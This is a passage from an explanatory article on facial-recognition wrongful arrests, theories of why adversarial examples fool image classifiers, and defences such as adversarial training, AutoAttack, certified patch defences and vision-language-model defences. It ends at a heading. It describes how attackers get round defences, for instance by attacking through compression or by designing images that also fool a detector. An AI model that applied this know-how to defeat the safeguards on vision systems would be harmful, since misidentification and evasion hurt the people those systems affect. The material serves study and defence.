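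The search used the photograph on the fake card, according to later reports, which correct Tom's Hardware's statement that detectives searched with surveillance footage. Fargo's police chief at the time admitted that his officers had wrongly believed the search also covered the bank footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). He added that a person's picture on a fake identity card doesn't prove that the person used it.

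The software may therefore have made no error. If the thief had put a photograph of Lipps on the card, Clearview matched it correctly, and the mistake was to assume that the person on the card was the person in the bank. If the card showed someone else, the match was false. In either case, the police could have compared Lipps more carefully with the woman in the footage. Lipps says in her lawsuit that the two differed in build and facial features, and that she has a neck tattoo, which the other woman did not.

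Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to the lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Both departments had the same result from the software, so that result can't explain why only one of them pursued her. Clearview requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that, according to the complaint, West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on a match alone.

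### Jalil Richardson

Also in April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park and then learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale.

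Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he was held for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2026. He said he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

A similarity score, such as an "85 percent match", doesn't take the size of the gallery into account, so it isn't the probability that the software has found the right man. If one stranger in a million would score 85 or more against the footage, a gallery of 10 million people would contain about ten such strangers. Even if the real seller were also in the gallery and scored about the same, picking one of the eleven at random would be right only about 9% of the time.

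The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, whose investigator had also run the search that named Dillon, denied that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. A line-up also tests resemblance, so it adds little to a face search. The time cards were much better evidence because a lookalike would not have worked Richardson's hours.

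### Counting the wrongful arrests

In the spring of 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 wrongful arrests. By June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15, and in September Garvie counted at least 16. The Tom's Hardware report on Lipps had counted at least nine. Cases can take years to become public, so the higher counts don't mean that police made several new mistakes within a few months. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, was arrested in 2021.

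Her case also shows how a warning can get lost as people pass information along. Someone on a mailing list for police and private investigators ran a face search on a picture of a bank fraud suspect in Maryland and sent back Williams's name. A bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Officers thought the pictures looked alike and didn't check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail.

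Other police forces missed even plainer signs that they had the wrong person. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. New Jersey police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone other than Nijeer Parks.

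The count can't give an error rate for police searches, because nobody knows how many arrests follow them nationwide. New York police alone recorded 2,878 such arrests between October 2011 and April 2017. Some wrongful arrests probably never reach the press, especially when the defendant doesn't learn that police used face recognition.

Some authorities now require more than a face match to justify an arrest. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face search. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest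 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that the detective was not immune from the lawsuit at this stage. The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone.

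## Why the errors happen and whether people make them too

A false match in a large gallery is easy to explain, because the wrong person usually looks like the right one. It is harder to explain why a change that nobody can see makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, or why the same change often causes errors in a network that somebody else trained. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is generally accepted.

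### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes add up because a network's scores respond almost linearly to the pixels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this doesn't explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one. If the loss rose in a straight line, one full step along the signs of the gradient would reach the worst picture within the budget, yet Mądry and colleagues found that extra steps made their attack considerably stronger. This makes the linear account incomplete rather than wrong, since one step was enough to make the network misclassify the panda.

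More importantly, the account barely explains why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Later experiments suggest that the training images are part of the reason.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attack replaces the faint pattern of one class with that of another.

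They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is 0. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* above 0

E is the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change *δ* that the budget allows:

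E[min*_δ* *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* above 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

An invented example shows why accuracy and robustness can pull in different directions. Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each picture. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the classes better. An attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2. If the measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution, the results are:

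| Measurements used | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84% | 79% |
| Second only | 98% | 2% |
| Both, weighted for the best ordinary accuracy | 99% | 8% |

Ordinary training would choose the last classifier, which is nearly always right until someone attacks it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case and prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the distances that separate the classes.

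The researchers tested the idea on real photographs by building new training sets. In one experiment, they used a network that had been hardened against attacks. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated picture until the hardened network computed nearly the same features for both, then gave the altered picture the photograph's label. Any patterns that the hardened network did not use came from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

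A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly accurate on normal test photographs, even under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. Picture size and training method were the same in both cases, so neither can be the whole cause of the fragility.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

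In the paper's best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A photograph of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

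In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, for instance relabeling every dog as a cat.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

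Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned what the animals look like would score even lower, because it would have learned to call dogs cats and would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The 43.7% score must therefore come from something other than the visible animal.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected several replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), showed that the small alterations also carry some information about the new label in robust features. A network can gain a little accuracy from this leak when the new labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues answered that assigning the new labels by a fixed rule controls for the leak. This answer is convincing because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

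In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and the model still did well on the original test set. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If a network's mistakes contain enough information about how it sorts pictures, a second network may learn to copy it, so success with wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the alterations contain useful patterns.

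As further evidence, Ilyas and colleagues trained five different network designs on the altered pictures with fixed-rule labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because networks learn the same faint patterns, although five designs is a small sample.

In a third reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to cause the problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features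 from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

It is also unclear what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would fit the abstract pattern that a network called a baseball because of its red stitching. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, which is whether a network can learn good general representations from these patterns alone. It concludes that they are less useful than ordinary patterns by this test.

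The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are still the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because changing the training data of real image classifiers changed their behaviour as predicted. A similar mechanism may cause some errors that involve no attacker. A classifier that relies on snow to recognise a shovel also uses a pattern that is usually right, though one that anyone can see.

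### More features than the network has room for

The errors may also come from how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often picture each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers. A layer with 500 numbers can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but the network may need thousands of features. It can represent them all by using directions that are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

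Overlap makes features interfere. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, of length one, then the network reads feature *j* as

*aⱼ* + the sum over all other features of *aᵢ* × (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*)

The term in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In an ordinary photograph most features are absent, so the sum stays small. An attacker can switch on many features slightly. If 100 of them each have a cosine of 0.1 with the cat feature and a strength of 0.1, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as the cat feature would at full strength. The arithmetic is much like Goodfellow and colleagues', except that the small effects come from features instead of pixels.

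Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks easier to attack. They used very small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them the network fit in. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, except around the point where the features formed opposite pairs. Training networks to resist attacks also reduced the overlap.

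The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can yet set the amount of overlap in them. Gorton and Lewis instead trained a second network to break down the layers of the classifier ResNet18 into separate features. This worked better for versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, which suggests that those versions have less overlap. In the last group of layers, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

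Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. They used small networks that had to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest total. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, the attacks found by gradient search closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial examples for a network with as many dimensions as classes.

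The results from the small networks also suggest why an attack made for one network can fool another. When the training data did not determine how the features were arranged, each network learned its own arrangement and only 5% of attacks transferred between two networks, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer just before the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how far an attack moved the scores of all the classes it wasn't aimed at, and how well the overlaps predicted those movements. The results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were:

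| Numbers in the narrow layer | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correlation between prediction and attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best for a classifier with too few dimensions to perform well. It explains very little once there is one dimension per class, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have far more dimensions than that, are still easy to fool. Overlap between the final classes therefore can't be the main cause in those networks, though overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

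Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. After training against attacks, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features. His settings nearly guaranteed this result, because the attack could change the input by roughly five or more times the full value of a weak feature, leaving the network little reason to keep any of them. He didn't test a real network.

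### How far each class extends

Salvatore and colleagues look at the pictures instead of the network's inner workings. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible pictures to which the network gives a softmax score above 0.9 for that class. They ask how many dimensions this set has.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. To find members of the set, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the score passed the threshold. They then measured how the resulting pictures vary, using the participation ratio:

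*d* = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … )² ÷ (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … )

Each *λ* is the variance of the pictures along one independent direction. With variances of 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 64 ÷ 32 = 2, because the pictures vary equally in two directions. With variances of 4, 0.04 and 0.04, it is 1.04, because almost all the variation lies in one direction.

| Network and pictures | Numbers per picture | Dimensions of the network's class | Dimensions of real photographs of a class |
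|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | More than 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | More than 135,000 | About 20 |

The ImageNet test used a softmax threshold of 0.8. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs.

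For CLIP, the researchers counted a picture as matching a phrase, such as "a photo of a bedroom", if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.6. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple description. As a control, the researchers also tested the gibberish phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of pictures matching it had about as many dimensions as the sets for real phrases, and the pictures looked like noise in both cases.

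Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large sets explain adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture. They make this precise for an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(*D* − *d*) ÷ 6 + max(0, √(*d* ÷ 6) − *R*)²

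*R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid does not extend. Each adds 1/6 on average. With *D* = 3,072, this term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term applies only if the random picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend. In the researchers' simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's number of dimensions rose.

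A squared distance of 50 is still far too large for an ordinary attack, since a budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The ellipsoid shows that more dimensions bring a class closer, but not that it becomes close enough for such an attack to reach.

The researchers then compared 18 networks for CIFAR-10, most of them hardened against attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have classes with fewer dimensions, and those classes lay further from random noise. The most robust networks had about 250 dimensions per class. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the horse, dog and deer classes had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and some of the pictures the search produced for them looked like the animals. The ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

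### What sampling from noise can establish

The search starts from noise and stops as soon as a picture passes the threshold. If a network is easy to fool, the noise has to change very little, so the final pictures vary in almost the same ways as the noise. With a million samples, the number the researchers used, pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet, almost exactly the figures for the two standard networks. The gibberish phrase may match the real phrases for the same reason.

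The high dimension is therefore partly another measure of fragility. With a robust network, the search has to change the noise a lot, which would lower the participation ratio whatever the true shape of the class. Some of the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy may come from the method.

The samples show that each class has members near random noise in practically every direction. But a class can extend in every direction and still take up little of image space, so the samples don't show that a class "fills up nearly all of image space", as the paper claims. A picture can score above 0.9 for only one class, so the ten CIFAR-10 classes can't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space.

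The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set contains every picture it would accept, whereas the human figure comes from photographs people have taken. People would also recognise a cat in a sketch, in odd colours or under static, so the set of pictures they would accept must be larger than the photographs suggest.

Salvatore and colleagues answer one possible objection to starting from noise by repeating the search from real photographs. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. However, their comparison of existing networks doesn't establish their claim that low dimension is necessary for robustness, because hardening may reduce both fragility and dimension without one causing the other. One of the 18 networks reached a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its frog class still had 3,016 dimensions. To test the claim, someone would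 have to reduce the dimensions directly and see whether the network then resists attacks.

### People who see altered pictures

According to Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarial example is an error only by human standards, because the network responds to a pattern that does predict the label. This raises the question of whether people respond to these patterns at all.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people pictures altered to fool ten networks at once, with each pixel value changed by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each picture appeared for less than a tenth of a second before a flickering pattern replaced it. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

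People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same alterations added upside down, so the amount of disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. When shown pictures that contained neither of the two options but were altered towards one of them, participants chose that option more often than chance. However, alterations of up to 32/255 are large enough to see, and the result doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes if they had time to look properly.

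In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess a machine's answer. In one experiment, participants saw the abstract patterns made by Nguyen and colleagues, each with two labels to choose from, the network's own and a random alternative. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The patterns therefore contain clues that people can use. But choosing "baseball" over an unrelated word is much easier than coming up with it, and people can guess that a machine would answer "baseball" without seeing a baseball themselves.

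Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, used much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. They altered one picture in two ways, for example towards "cat" and towards "truck", and asked which version looked more like a cat. Neither looked more like a cat than the other, so people unaffected by the changes would choose each version half the time. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

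People are therefore slightly sensitive to at least some of the patterns that networks use, which gives some support to the view that the patterns are in the pictures and not only in the networks. But having a small preference between two pictures of a vase is very different from classifying the vase as a cat, as a network does.

### Whether robust classifiers sort pictures as people do

If hardening removes a network's reliance on patterns that people don't see, hardened networks might be expected to judge pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four hardened ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels,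 so chance was again 50%. Ten of them judged each picture.

| Predicting a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other people who saw those pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other hardened classifiers, on all the pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% |

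The average in the first row had to be 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. Reznik and colleagues show by simulation that a classifier that judged like a person could still have reached 85% to 88%. The near-chance results therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but they don't show that each of them judges at random.

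The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison, because the researchers hadn't used them to make the pictures. On average they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with participants more often.

This result is consistent with the classifiers' robustness, which applies only to small changes to ordinary photographs. The generated pictures are not small alterations of any photograph, and training against attacks doesn't teach a classifier how to label them. The result means that resisting small attacks isn't enough to make a classifier interpret images as people do.

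The comparison still favours people in one respect, because Reznik and colleagues could check each classifier's scores thousands of times while searching for pictures it would misclassify. Nobody can yet do the same with an individual person, so people may have blind spots that no experiment has found.

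## Defences and how well they hold

Adversarial training means training a classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The hardened classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared with people were all trained this way, as were the top-ranked networks on the main public leaderboard. The training protects fairly well against small pixel changes but does little against patches, printed glasses or lookalikes, which need other safeguards.

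### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written *θ*, to make the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training tries to keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

min*_θ* E[ max*_δ* loss(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], where no entry of *δ* is larger than *ε*

E is the average over the training pictures *x* with their correct labels *y*. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to approximate it. One training step then runs like this:

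1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture, using the network's current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures for the original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the altered pictures and attack the next batch with the new weights.

If the network gives a photograph of a cat a softmax score of 0.90 for "cat", the loss is 0.11 and ordinary training makes only a small correction. If an attack lowers the score to 0.10, the loss rises to 2.30 and adversarial training makes a much larger correction.

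An attack with seven gradient steps needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network, so each training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Kilany and Mahfouz also warn that networks hardened against particular attacks remain vulnerable to attacks that work differently.

### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a standard set of attacks. On 2 April 2026 it listed 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The first three rows below come from that list, and the ImageNet figures come from Reznik and colleagues:

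| Network | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L was among the highest-ranked ImageNet networks on the leaderboard in February 2025. It was tested with half the other network's perturbation budget and on 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the last two rows don't show which network is better defended.

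The best CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024 and still ranks first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It was trained with 300 million synthetic pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs. An attacker who has its weights can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, using changes that people barely notice.

Hardened networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the leaderboard to ordinarily trained networks. When the designs were identical, the hardened version was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 77.94% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. This larger gap overstates the effect of hardening because it also reflects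 differences in design and training data.

Protection against small pixel changes doesn't necessarily extend to other changes. The leaderboard's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three hardened networks labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Hardening does help on average across many kinds of corruption, though not in this fog test.

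### Why many defences failed

Many published defences made the attacker's search harder without removing the errors. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. But changing a pixel from 47 to 49 changes its rounded value from 32 to 64. The attacker can find such changes by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, as the printing attacks did with the straight-through estimator.

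Another way to hide the gradient is to make the defence random, for instance by resizing each picture by a random amount. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, just as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints. RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each picture because, according to its documentation, they often obstruct gradient attacks without making the network much more robust.

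Other defences looked strong because researchers attacked only the classifier and ignored the defence in front of it. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, measured how much this matters. They compressed each picture before classification, hoping to remove the attacker's changes. Besides JPEG, they tried two learned methods, ELIC and HiFiC, which use neural networks to compress pictures. With a budget of 8/255, ResNet50 labelled this share of pictures correctly:

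| Defence | Attack ignores the compression | Attack takes the compression into account |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 98% | 21% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% |

Without any defence the figure was 4%. According to the paper's abstract, the compression methods stay substantially effective against an attacker who takes them into account. The right-hand column hardly supports that, because the test used only ten easy classes and guessing would score 10%. The attack also took only ten steps, and a longer one might have done more damage.

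### What AutoAttack measures

Researchers used to choose and tune the attacks on their own defences, which made weak tests easy to publish. AutoAttack replaced this with four attacks in fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step sizes
- a targeted version of Auto-PGD that uses a different loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
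- Square, which changes square areas of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients

A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one face classifier, trained with a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data, got 95.0% of unaltered pictures right. With a budget of about 8/255, its accuracy was 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD. Under all four together it was zero, because every picture that survived one attack was misclassified under another.

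*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that in a large study AutoAttack improved on almost all the researchers' own tests, finding errors they had missed. Four of the published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, because it can miss harmful changes that exist within the budget. The accuracy it reports under attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

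RobustBench also records the results of attacks designed for one particular defence. Three of its entries add an extra component to a network that was already hardened:

| Hardened network | Robust accuracy without the addition | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
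| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appeared to improve robustness when tested with AutoAttack, but under the tailored attacks all three modified networks were less robust than the originals. Bunzel names the version that scored 75.28% as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, but the leaderboard ranks it second because of its result against the tailored attack.

### Certificates and patches

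A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the label of a given picture. One way to get one is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. For example, if a score equals 2*a* − *b*, and the attacker can move *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The picture has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

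These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a proof often fails even when no successful attack exists. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one network from 2020 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the proven lower bound of 32.24% almost matches the upper bound of 32.64% found with AutoAttack. This robustness came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, since the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

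Defences that assume a limit on how much each pixel changes don't help against a patch, which covers only part of the picture but can change that part completely. Simple patch defences look for an area with unusually strong contrast and cover it up. An attacker who knows this rule can try to design a patch that avoids detection.

Certified defences limit how much any patch can influence the answer. One type shows a classifier only one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and counts each answer as a vote. If the picture is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel band starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge, there are 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the bands, wherever it is.

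Suppose "banana" gets 150 votes and "toaster" gets 40. In the worst case the patch moves 50 votes from banana to toaster, and banana still wins by 100 to 90. With a count of 140 to 50, the same patch could make toaster win by 100 to 90, so the picture would get no certificate. The method works without locating the patch or identifying what is printed on it. However, a classifier given only a narrow band of the picture recognises fewer objects, so the protection usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

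Another type of defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks, chosen so that at least one will hide a patch of the permitted size wherever it is placed. It tests the classifier on the unaltered picture with every pair of masks. If the classifier gives the right label each time, a fixed rule for comparing its answers on masked pictures can guarantee the right label after someone adds such a patch.

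Either guarantee holds only for the patch size, shape and number that the proof assumes, so a proof for one small square doesn't cover a larger sticker or a pair of glasses. Each proof also applies only to a single picture. A certified accuracy of 60% would mean that 60% of the test pictures were correctly labelled and provably safe from such a patch, not that a new picture has a 60% chance of surviving an attack.

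### Defences for vision-language models in 2026

Retraining a whole vision-language model on images altered to fool it usually takes too much computation. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train only the image encoder to resist such images, then put it back into the model.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) defends a vision-language model by rewording the question, without changing the model itself. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the question in five ways and breaks each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all 15, GPT-4.1-mini combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the resulting five decides the final answer. The idea is that an altered picture may produce the wrong answer to one wording but not to most of them.

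At a budget of 2/255, a standard attack reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, to 25% on a set of unusual generated pictures. With the defence, accuracy was 57%. When Xu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence and averaged over its possible rewordings, accuracy was still between 53% and 55%.

These may not have been the strongest possible attacks. GPT-4.1-mini's weights are not public, so attackers could not compute gradients through the whole defence. Also, when Xu and colleagues raised the standard attack's budget from 2/255 to 8/255, accuracy with the defence fell only from 57% to 54%. An attacker with a large enough budget can always succeed, so such a small drop suggests that the attack missed changes that would have worked.

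The defence also improved commercial models' answers about pictures altered using LLaVA. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 67% to 76%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the attack, since the defence also raised LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%. The defence is slow, increasing the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds on a larger version of LLaVA. On that version, two earlier encoders hardened by retraining did better than the defence under the standard attack, scoring 61% and 63% compared with its 57%.

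Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, try to detect altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. They compare each picture with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food, then use a small network to test whether the pattern of similarities looks normal. They measure success by how often a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%.

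On CIFAR-10, with one of the image encoders tested, the detector scored 98.6% to 99.9% against five standard attacks. It scored 76.9% to 82.4% against attackers who designed their images to fool the detector too. The generated glasses that defeated Sharif and colleagues' detector also exploited knowledge of the detector they had to fool.

False alarms are another problem. In one of the standard tests, the detector caught 92.85% of altered pictures when Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed it to flag 5% of unaltered ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million unaltered pictures a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

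### Safeguards for face recognition

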